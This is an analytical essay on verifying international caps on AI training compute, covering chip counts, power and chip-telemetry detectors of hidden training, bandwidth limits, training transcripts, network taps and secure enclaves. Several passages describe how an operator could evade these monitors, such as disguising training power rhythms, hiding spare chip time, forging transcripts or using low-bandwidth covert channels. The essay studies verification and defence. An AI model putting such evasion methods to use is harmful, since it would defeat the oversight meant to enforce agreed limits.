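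In exchange, the inspected state has to trust the hardware. Its chips contain a key that it is not supposed to be able to read, and software that responds to a foreign server and may have come from a foreign manufacturer. The state can't easily tell whether that software does anything else. Scher and Thiergart note that location is not the main purpose of such mechanisms, which could also make a chip run only while it holds a license from an international regulator. A state might fear that a rival could use the same mechanism to disable the state's chips in a crisis. If existing chips prove too insecure, Scher and Thiergart expect it would take at least two years to develop better ones and convince both sides that they contain no deliberate backdoor. They think a small separate processor beside the chip might be ready sooner, but both sides would have to trust that as well.

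### What the inspecting state learns, and what it knew already

For large AI sites, a rival already knows much of what a count would reveal. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite pictures to estimate the number of chips at one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out that the servers in the site's four buildings could draw 286 megawatts. Three of the buildings showed several signs of being in use, including colored smears on some of the cooling fans, which showed that the fans were turning. The fourth had not yet shown any. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs in operation.

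The AI chips at Huawei's Horinger site together have the computing power of an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. A count at Horinger would replace the estimate with an exact figure, but it would add little to what an enemy knows about where to strike, because Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* already gives a dated history of the site building by building. Epoch AI also tracks 96 of the largest AI sites, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

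National totals are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates. One adds up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western computing, and comes to the equivalent of about 2.7 million H100s. The other, based on how much computing China's AI companies seem to need, comes to 2.8 million. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the second analyst had seen the first figure and admits to a lot of guessing. A count would settle the total, at least for chips on Chinese soil. A state that is weaker than its rivals believe may want to avoid such disclosure, as the British Admiralty did in 1932.

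Outsiders also estimate Chinese chip production. Cottier and Bye cite figures of 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs sold by the end of March 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei. Monitors at a factory's gates would replace such estimates with running totals. Washington could then see how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them.

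Chips that a state obtained despite sanctions are even more awkward, because handling a chip can reveal where it came from. SemiAnalysis reports that the US government and others obtained Huawei's Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one of them contained silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei had bought about $500 million worth through another company, Sophgo. The serial number alone might be enough to trace a smuggled Nvidia chip, since Nvidia's records could lead to the first buyer and from there to the smugglers. Inspectors could attach their own tags and ignore the manufacturer's numbers, but then they could no longer use sales records to look for chips missing from the list.

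The table gives a subjective ranking of these disclosures by the extra harm a state under export controls might expect from each, given what outsiders already know.

| What inspectors learn | What a rival could do with it | What outsiders already have | Extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or little-known sites | Attack or sabotage them | Very little | High |
| Smuggled or sanctioned chips | Prosecute suppliers and close the route | A few examined chips, rough totals | High if there are many |
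| Domestic chip output | Aim export controls at the weakest point | Estimates from sales and memory supply | Medium to high |
| Total national capacity | Judge how far ahead or behind the state is | Estimates with wide margins | Medium |
| Cabling and layout inside the halls | Copy the design, guess the purpose | Suppliers' documents | Low to medium |
| Large sites and their cooling | Attack or sabotage them | Satellite pictures, public maps | Low |

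The United States would rank these concerns differently. It has no smuggled chips to hide, and its main chip designers report their sales figures to investors, so it would worry mostly about revealing its sites. The same count could therefore harm China more than the United States, even under identical rules.

### Whether a count reveals anything about models

The case for counting AI chips depends heavily on the premise that a count reveals no model designs. This holds for standard commercial chips. An H100 looks the same whichever model it is running, and an inspector cannot see a model's weights, training data or code by looking at a rack. A rival learns how large a training run the chips could carry out, but not what they were used for.

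The premise is weaker with custom chips. A company that designs chips for its own models chooses how much memory each chip has, how the chips connect and what kinds of arithmetic they do best, and those choices reflect the models it expects to build. A serial number doesn't reveal these choices, but Baker's declarations would include technical specifications, and a rival could examine a chip that the owner had to send in. Some chips may also do only one kind of work. Scher and Thiergart recommend developing chips that can run models for users but not train them, and a registry that listed these separately would show how a state divides its computing between serving users and training.

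The cabling may also indicate what the chips are for. In large training runs, chips exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users with text requires far less traffic in and out of each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent forbidden training, for example by giving groups of 128 chips fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside. An inspector who sees fast connections among tens of thousands of chips can therefore infer that the owner probably built the site for training. This evidence is weak, since Huawei designed the servers at Horinger for both purposes, and the cabling reveals little about the design of any model, but it can help a spy choose which sites to look at next.

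Repeated counts reveal more than a single one. If a registry shows thousands of chips moving to one site over a few weeks, a rival may guess that a large training run is coming. Updating the registry only a few times a year would make this harder to infer, but would also leave more time to move chips without anyone noticing.

What a count reveals depends largely on what inspectors may read from a chip. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, also proposed checking a random sample of chips and tracking new ones through the supply chain. In that plan, however, inspectors analyze a log of each chip's activity to find out whether it took part in a forbidden training run. They might visit the same racks as inspectors who only count chips, but they would read more from each chip. A state that agrees to a count will want firm limits on what inspectors can plug in, especially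 if inspectors ask for chips to be switched on because they fear that some servers are dummies.

### Missile bases and data centers

Baker argued in 2023 that states could tolerate declaring where their AI chips are. Nearly all states have told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. Two years later, Baker and colleagues cited the missile bases to argue that declaring ownership is less sensitive than declaring use, because declaring use puts model weights at risk. To misuse a list of data centers, an enemy would still have to attack them, and Baker and colleagues suggest that deterrence and shielding could reduce this risk. They add that the secured computers they propose for declarations of use could also protect ownership lists, although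 inspectors would still need the address of any site they visit.

Theft of model weights could happen at any time and would end a company's lead. An attack on a data center is less likely but would do far more damage. If governments put military security ahead of economic power, as Vaynman and Volpe assume, some may fear revealing the list of sites more than revealing the training records.

When the superpowers told each other where their weapons were based, they also kept the right to move them if they felt threatened. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let either side suspend almost the whole inspection system in a crisis while it dispersed its forces. According to an analysis Baker cites, this was because neither side would accept restrictions on measures to keep its forces from being destroyed.

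A state can't quickly disperse a data center to protect it from attack. Epoch AI estimates that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to go from the start of work on the shell to full capacity. Trucks could carry the chips away, but the chips would need power and cooling wherever they went, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city. Shielding would also be difficult, because some of the cooling equipment at Horinger is on the roofs, and an attacker could stop the chips without hitting them by destroying that equipment or cutting the power lines.

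Deterrence may also protect data centers less well than nuclear missile bases. A strike on a missile base could start a nuclear war, but a state might expect to get away with sabotaging a commercial data center or attacking it through its computer networks. Baker and colleagues include cyber and physical attacks among the possible responses to a serious violation, though they hope the threat would be enough. They also note that known locations could inform enforcement. A government could reasonably worry that other states would use its declaration to choose targets.

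But keeping a site secret does not make it safe. Israel bombed a suspected reactor that Syria had never declared. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that Iran had declared, but by Baker's account Western intelligence had probably known of the main sites before Iran reported them. Large AI data centers are at least as easy to find. Baker's conclusion holds for them, mainly because declaring a site that anyone can find on a map adds little danger. It is much weaker for small sites and weakest for secret military ones, because declaring those would reveal where they are. A chip agreement could borrow START's crisis clause and let a state suspend inspections when it feared an attack, but its rival would already know where the declared sites were.

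## What measuring a training run reveals

Inspectors can count chips by reading only their serial numbers. To measure a training run, they can look for evidence at the power line outside the building, in the developer's own files, or somewhere in between. The closer they get to those files, the better they can generally measure the run and the more they learn about the model. The table lists the options from least to most intrusive.

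| What inspectors observe | What it tells them about the size of a run | What else it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | A loose upper limit, and often whether training is under way | How busy the site is and when; with fast sensors near a chip, parts of the model's design |
| Network traffic between chips | How many chips worked together, and so an upper limit | How the developer divides a model among chips; far more if inspectors read the content |
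| Job logs and chip-hours | A range, which narrows if inspectors know how efficiently the chips ran | Research schedules, failed runs, customers |
| Code, data and saved copies of the model | Close to the exact figure | The model and the method of making it |

### Power and cooling

A monthly electricity reading shows rivals little more than how much of a site's capacity was in use. They can often already estimate a large site's capacity from satellite pictures, as analysts did for Huawei's site at Horinger.

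More frequent power readings reveal more, because training and serving users draw power differently. Training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), although the site's power can fall to 20–25% within seconds when many chips go idle. Demand from users fluctuates at random. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3% of the power supply to spare, because the chips peaked together, while serving users left about 21%.

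*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for a regular rhythm in a site's power draw. During a large training run, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall at the same rate. That rate changes as hardware heats up or degrades, so the detector follows it with a tracking method from passive sonar. In simulations, five minutes of readings, taken only twice a second, were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false alarm rate of 1%.

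They also simulated eight ways of hiding the beat. Only one worked, and it concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, the disguise also meant the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. But all the power readings came from a mathematical model of a data center, not a real one, and enough energy storage between the chips and the meter could smooth out the beat entirely. Other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

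Even a perfect detector of this kind would not be enough to enforce a run cap, because a cap permits training below a certain size. An inspector who sees the beat can tell that many chips are probably training something, but not how many FLOP the run has used.

Total energy looks like a better guide to size, since every operation uses some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could miss. The difficulty is that operations don't all cost the same. On Nvidia A100 chips, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the number format. If inspectors know the format of the declared work, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), which is still a factor of two. An owner whose declared work costs less than inspectors must allow for can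 spend the difference on something else. In simplified form, with energy in picojoules:

hidden operations ≤ [(2.19 − 1.10) × declared operations + uncertainty about idle power] ÷ 0.51

The 0.51 is the least that a hidden operation might cost. Each declared operation therefore leaves enough energy for about two hidden ones, as long as the chip has time to perform them. In the worst case, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.)

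Perhaps no real schedule of work could reach that limit, but Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% of a real chip's capacity in a test. In the earlier example of a state with 100,000 chips and a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the hidden work would pass 10^26 operations in about 28 days if the same fraction held for every chip. This overstates the danger, because the hidden work in the test used a number format that Kimpson and colleagues consider unsuitable for training a frontier model, but power alone still gives only a weak limit.

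To lower the limit to 0.059, inspectors would have to re-run the declared work on their own hardware and measure how much energy it needs. They would also have to know the clock speed of the owner's chips, and nobody has a deployable way to observe that yet. The lower limit also depends on assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chips' idle power. Because inspectors need the developer's code and data to re-run the work, a power meter is unintrusive only if they can accept a looser limit.

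### Sensors closer to the chip

Measurements of individual chips distinguish training from other work quite well. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They used 1,404 runs on nine types of chip to build a classifier that recognized training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest types of disguised training, which the classifier had not encountered before. For training spread over several chips, which is more relevant to large runs, it caught at least 99.6% of cases, partly by using the traffic between chips. But these tests used at most eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari also assumed that the owner could not falsify the readings, and Kimpson and colleagues point out that the hardware protections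 this requires do not exist yet.

An outside sensor avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, serving users and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, testing each disguise on a classifier that had learned from the other three. It detected three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the brief moment when training updates the weights raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

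Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the declared work and had a monitor raise an alarm at anything that looked different from it. In tests on one H200, the monitor found all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

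To make the reference recordings, however, inspectors need temporary access to the owner's chips, and the owner might secretly train a model during that time. Kimpson found that even a little training in the reference can keep the monitor from detecting training later, with no outward sign of the failure. If the reference instead leaves out some permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, so inspectors notice the mistake.

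One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms from thousands of chips at once, but none of these three experiments used a cluster large enough to test that.

The same signals also carry information about the model. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which observers worked out a model's architecture and settings from a chip's magnetic emissions or its memory traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which observers recovered weights, and others in which they reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active.

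Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the classifier has no access to weights, data or code. The readings don't expose that content, but one of the nine is the amount of memory in use, and the total across a job's chips gives an upper limit on the size of the model. Slower or more distant sensors should reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp lost little accuracy when they cut their sampling rate 256-fold, so inspectors might be able to agree to a slower probe. A meter for the whole site blends the signals of thousands of chips. But these experiments measured how well inspectors can recognize training, not how much of a model's design someone could extract from the same recordings.

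### Traffic between chips

Because chips that train a model together keep exchanging data, inspectors who measure how much flows between which chips can see how large the working groups are. Suppose that over 100 days no group of more than 10,000 chips exchanged data at the rate that training requires. Even at full utilisation, a group of that size could perform only:

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP

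This is below the cap, so inspectors would not need to know what any group was doing. But the amount of computation a group could have done grows with time, and a group at full utilisation would pass 10^26 FLOP after 116 days. Inspectors would therefore have to keep measuring and ask questions about any large group that stayed together for months.

Traffic volumes reveal some of a developer's engineering. A developer has to split a model that is too big for one chip across several, and the pattern of exchanges between those chips offers clues about how the model is split. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected such patterns during the training of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights). A competitor would benefit from learning an efficient way to split a model.

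Baker and colleagues propose going further, with devices vetted by both states that would intercept the data chips send one another and compare it with the declared workload. This could reveal an undeclared run even if its power draw looked normal. But the intercepted data would include code and intermediate results from the model, so the devices would have to analyze it without showing it to the inspectors. Baker and colleagues say that both the devices and the method of analysis still need research. The strongest versions would also require redesigned hardware around the chips.

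### Limiting traffic instead of reading it

A less revealing alternative is to limit the traffic so that large training runs become impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips whose only connection to the outside is fast enough for text to and from users, but too slow for the updates that groups exchange when they train a model together.

Some invented numbers show why this could work. Suppose each group can send 10 megabytes a second. A group that produces 100,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), at about four bytes each, sends 0.4 megabytes a second, well within the limit. But if several groups train a trillion-parameter model together, each group has to share an update for every parameter after each step. At two bytes per update, that is 2 terabytes, which would take more than two days to send, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

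A single group could still train a model alone, but it would not get far:

128 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a year

At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 62 years. Inspectors would get this assurance by checking and monitoring the equipment, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this approach would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would learn how many of these chips there were and that the owner had set them aside for work other than large training runs, which is little more than a count would reveal.

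The arithmetic assumes that groups exchange full updates after every step. If they could exchange updates only once every thousand steps, they would need a thousandth of the traffic. Scher and Thiergart consider progress in this kind of distributed training one of the main difficulties for verification. Negotiators would have to tighten the limit as methods improved.

The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Video takes much more data than text, some scientific programs need thousands of closely connected chips, and loading a new trillion-parameter model through the slow connection would take more than two days. A run cap also permits training runs far too large for 128 chips, so developers would need clusters without the limit, and inspectors would have to check those clusters in some other way.

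### Job logs and chip-hours

A job log lists which chips ran each job, and when. For the state that declared a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips over 72 days, the log would show 1.44 million chip-days. That matches the declared figure if the chips ran at 40% utilisation, but at full utilisation they would have performed 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the cap.

Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently the chips ran. This run would have exceeded the cap only if utilisation was above 80%. If both states agreed that nobody can exceed 60%, the log would be enough to show that the run stayed under the cap. But the achievable utilisation depends on the workload and the cluster, and Baker and colleagues list estimating it as an open problem. The number format matters too. Kimpson and colleagues note that an A100's published top speed is twice as high in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit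 one, so an agreement would have to specify how to count each kind of operation.

Logs also contain details that inspectors don't need, including how long each project lasted, how many runs failed, how the developer divides its chips between research and users, and who rented the rest. The operator could replace names with codes, but a rival could still see when a large run began and ended, and might match it to a model the developer released months later. Because the operator writes the log, inspectors also need other evidence that it is accurate.

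### From size to design

The size of a run doesn't reveal the model by itself, but simple arithmetic connects the two. When a model processes a token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training then works backward through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as much computation, as Rahman and Tajdari note, or another 4 FLOP. Therefore:

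training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Chinchilla, the DeepMind model named in the title of Shavit's paper, the formula gives a result close to Shavit's figure. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shavit lists 5.76 × 10^23.

A total of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP leaves both the parameters and the tokens unknown. It fits a model with 10^12 parameters and 5.8 × 10^13 tokens, but also one with 5 × 10^12 parameters and 1.2 × 10^13 tokens. If inspectors also learn that the developer used 2 × 10^13 tokens, the number of parameters follows:

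3.5 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^12

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those models, the formula gives the number of active parameters, which is smaller than the total.

Facts that look harmless separately can therefore reveal a model's size when combined. An inspector might learn the total compute from chip-hours and the number of tokens from the size of the training files. A rival could also guess the model's size from the total compute alone. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, and a rival who assumed the same ratio would infer about 1.7 × 10^12 parameters from a total of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. In this example the guess would be too low, because the developer used only about seven tokens per parameter.

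Inspectors could agree to report only whether a run was below the cap, but they would still have to confirm its size. The most direct way is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, so the best evidence of a run's size also partly describes the model.

### The training transcript

Shavit proposed a four-step way to check the developer's own records without handing them to inspectors. It relies on a training transcript, which contains what someone would need to repeat the run: the settings, the training data in the order it was used, and copies of the model saved at intervals.

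1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly pauses it and saves the part of the model in its memory. It also records a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the saved part without showing it. If the owner knew the schedule, it could swap in a different model just beforehand.
2. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the commitments. The owner has to provide commitments to a transcript that explains each one.
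3. The owner loads the full transcript onto a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster starts from one saved copy of the model, repeats the recorded training up to the next copy, and compares the results. They should nearly match, though small variations in the hardware prevent an exact match. Inspectors repeat this for a sample of segments.
4. If the transcript holds up, the cluster checks whether the run followed the rules and reports the answer.

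Inspectors would have to examine few chips to catch a very large training run. Shavit considered an owner with 100,000 chips and a threshold of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Examining about 60 chips a year would give inspectors a 90% chance of catching, within a month, a run that used twice the threshold. A run that large involves so many chips that a randomly chosen one has probably been used in it. If the threshold were the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year.

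Checking the transcript could take more computing time or storage. Suppose it has 1,000 segments and 5% of them are false. Re-running 59 random segments gives a 95% chance of including a false one. But in a run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 59 segments amount to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would keep a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips busy for about 20 months. With 100,000 shorter segments, the same check would take six days, but the developer would have to store 100,000 copies of the model. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the 2.9-trillion-parameter model takes up 5.8 terabytes, so the copies would fill 580 petabytes.

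### What the transcript still lacks

Shavit acknowledged open problems in the design, and some of the most serious remain. One is that an owner might forge a transcript that passes the re-run. By 2023, researchers had defeated earlier checks of this kind, and Shavit had no provably secure replacement. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed testing for data and code designed to fool partial re-running as an unsolved problem.

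Shavit suggested making forgery harder by having developers commit to the data and settings before a run begins. This doesn't work easily for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the training data doesn't exist yet when the run starts. Developers now use reinforcement learning much more than they did in 2023.

A state can also hide spare chip time behind a genuine transcript. If the run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP could have reached 60% utilisation instead of the declared 40%, it would have needed only 0.96 million chip-days, not 1.44 million. At 60% utilisation, the other 0.48 million chip-days are enough for another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is another reason inspectors need to estimate the best utilisation a workload could have achieved.

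Finally, it is hard to detect on a chip whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Shavit therefore accepted that some chips would be exempt until someone found a reliable way to recognize large-scale training. The classifiers from 2026 could help, if they work on real clusters outside the laboratory.

### Accounting for everyone else's work

A transcript can show that a declared run stayed below the cap. To establish that the developer did not train a larger model on other chips, inspectors also need compute accounting that covers most of the available chip time.

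Over 100 days, 100,000 chips provide 10 million chip-days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days at 40% utilisation and 1.9 million at 60%. To rule out a run at 60% utilisation, inspectors have to account for about 81% of the chip time. If they want the margin that Baker and colleagues suggest and set their threshold at half the cap, they have to account for about 90%.

Suppose the state says its chips spent 15% of their time on one large training run, 15% on small experiments, 45% on serving users and 20% on outside customers, and were idle for the other 5%. The customers' share comes to 2 million chip-days, which is enough for a forbidden run at 60% utilisation. Inspectors therefore can't leave the customers out, even if the developer's own records are perfect. They may have to ask what a bank or a drug company was computing, although neither has anything to do with the agreement.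 The data center's operator may not know, and may have promised its customers not to look. Some customers may be military or intelligence agencies.

Shavit's system has a similar effect. The owner has to supply a transcript for every training run, however small, on a sampled chip, because inspectors can't tell from a piece of a model whether the whole model is small or large.

The accounting must also have no long gaps. If 5% of chip time is unexplained, that is equivalent to 5,000 chips, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 19 months at 40% utilisation.

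Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors can reduce the intrusion by using different methods for different chips. In the example, bandwidth limits on the chips that serve users and outside customers would cover 65% of the time without revealing anyone's work. A transcript of the large run would bring that to 80%, and inspectors would then have to look at some of the small experiments to reach 81% or 90%. This would spare most of the customers but not the developer, whose most valuable work is in the part that still needs close inspection. The approach also depends on customers being able to work within the limits.

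### What Anthropic would not publish

Developers may guard information about their research even when it includes no code or weights. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Much of this evidence is closer to job logs than to a training transcript. The staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

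METR could publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

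This is only one company's decision about what to publish, and METR was studying the pace of research, which takes more information than measuring one training run. METR's staff also saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, so the company was evidently willing to show an outsider things it didn't want its competitors to read. Treaty inspectors would be a harder case, because they would work for a rival government or for an international body in which that government had a say. Anthropic could rely on METR to keep the redacted evidence to itself, but an inspected state would need some other assurance that its secrets would not reach its rival's developers.

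## Checking a training run without reading it

An inspector who never sees a developer's records cannot pass them to a rival. Several designs would therefore have computers examine the records in isolation and give the inspecting state little more than a yes or a no. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. If these designs work, inspecting a training run would reveal little beyond what the accompanying chip count already reveals. But under each design the two states would have to trust something else in place of the inspectors, and nobody has yet shown one working on a large training run.

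### From the cable to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a design that rival states could add to existing data centers. It follows a single request from a user. To enforce a cap on training, inspectors have to confirm that declared requests were real, because a state could train a forbidden model during chip time that it declares as serving users.

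1. The request enters a group of chips through a fiber-optic cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A splitter, which is little more than strands of glass fused together, sends a copy of the light to a device called a network tap.
2. The tap cuts the traffic into blocks and computes a commitment to each one, without knowing where a file begins or what it contains. Both states store the commitments. Only the owner keeps the traffic.
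3. Later, the inspecting state picks some commitments at random and sends its choice over a one-way link.
4. The owner feeds the matching traffic into a sealed set of computers in the same data center, along with whatever they need to repeat the work. The computers check the traffic against the commitments, reassemble the request and run it through the declared model again.
5. If the answer matches and the work was permitted, the inspecting state gets back only the commitments it asked about. If not, it may also learn which blocks looked suspicious.

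The commitments come from a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing one letter of the record gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same string. The owner therefore can't replace a record after handing over the commitment. The inspecting state can't work out the record from the string, but it can guess a record, hash it and see whether the strings match. To prevent this, designers usually mix a secret random number into any record that someone might guess.

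Neither state has to trust the other's electronics. The owner also splits the tap's outgoing cable, recomputes every commitment and sees at once if the tap has sent anything else. The tap might still be designed to hide information in the timing or color of its light, so the owner's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, then sends it on at irregular intervals. The inspecting state then compares the re-sent signal with what its tap sent.

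The sealed computers check one another in a similar way. There are at least three sets from different suppliers: one that the owner trusts, one that the inspecting state trusts and one that a third party trusts. No data leaves them until their outputs match. The heavy computing can run on fast chips that nobody trusts, because a small trusted computer gives them the inputs but not the owner's claimed answer. A compromised chip can't copy that answer, so it can pass only by doing the computation.

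Disagreements between results can leak information. The inspecting state could make its computers give a wrong result on purpose, and each wrong result can carry one bit (a single yes or no). Cankaya proposes that the states agree in advance how many faults to tolerate before they investigate. That number would have to be small, because leaking even a few bits could matter when the computers hold model weights.

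### What a tap misses

A tap records what goes into and out of a group of chips, but not what the chips do. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) aim to stop a chip owner from secretly sending the results of undeclared work through the tapped cables. The owner might try radio signals or the power lines instead. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep these hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them.

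At one kilobit per second, smuggling out the 2.9-trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would take almost 1,500 years. But the model's answers are much smaller, and the same channel could carry about 30 tokens a second, enough for a few people to consult a secret model while it stays in the building.

Inspectors could look for such a model by filling a machine's memory with random data and then demanding random pieces of it back at short notice. If the memory still holds all the data, it has no room for anything else. This takes tens of minutes for a few hundred chips, plus hours for their disks. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's, so an owner might be able to send the data from a different machine.

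Training is harder to monitor than serving users, because so much of the traffic passes between the chips. Inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or sample the traffic inside it. Cankaya suggests starting by monitoring how models are served to users, and auditing finished models until methods for monitoring training are ready. Such audits may show what a model can do, but not how many FLOP went into it. In the meantime, taps could help account for the chip time of users and customers, but could not confirm the size of the declared run.

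Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The measured costs of a related method are higher. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that commits to intermediate results while it fine-tunes a model and later re-runs randomly chosen parts on protected hardware. It added 11–36% to the cost of training. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it also had to store 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

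Taps also put other secrets at risk. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the data center, which devices they touch and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals or sound. The monitoring equipment stays in place, whereas someone who counts chips can leave after a few days. The model is safer, but the rival may learn more about the cabling, the staff and their routines than it would from a count.

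### A jointly secured data center

The two states could bring selected records to one facility that both had checked, instead of sealing off computers in every data center. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes combining such a facility with simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers. According to the paper, states could verify rules on data-center AI this way within a few years if they made a serious effort.

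A single building is easier to guard than hundreds, but secret records have to be sent there, and it becomes the most valuable target for spies in either country. In Cankaya's design, confidential data never leaves the owner's premises, even in encrypted form.

Both states would have to trust the construction, the guards and the computers, and the computers are the hardest to trust. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components, and even an electron microscope will probably miss the change. A shared building therefore works better with separate sets of computers that check one another than with a single set that both sides must trust.

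The cost depends on how much work the computers have to repeat. Cankaya's sealed computers might fit in three server racks because they would re-run only a sample of users' requests. Checking the training transcript in the earlier example required a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. Three such clusters would contain 3% as many chips as they were checking, which seems affordable, but the states would have to secure far more than three racks.

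### Protection inside the chip

In confidential computing, a chip keeps data in a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip also signs a description of the software it has loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built in, so that someone far away can confirm what is running. This is called attestation. To check a cap on training compute, software that both states had approved could add up a run's FLOP in an enclave and report only whether the total passed the limit.

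*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this as a possible use but concludes that the technology needs more research before regulators can rely on it for AI chips. It also quotes an assessment that detailed workload checks are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although the techniques are getting closer.

The slowdown from secure enclaves is a lesser problem. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, cites a slowdown of less than 5% on Nvidia chips, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a negligible one for language models answering users on H200s. Neither result covers a training run on thousands of chips.

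Trust is a bigger obstacle. If China used Nvidia chips, Beijing would have to trust that an American company had not built in a backdoor. Washington would have to trust that Chinese engineers could not extract the signing key from a chip in their possession, an attack that Nvidia's current protections were not built to stop. If China used Huawei chips, Washington would have to trust both the manufacturer and the owner. Cankaya therefore avoids relying on enclaves between rival states.

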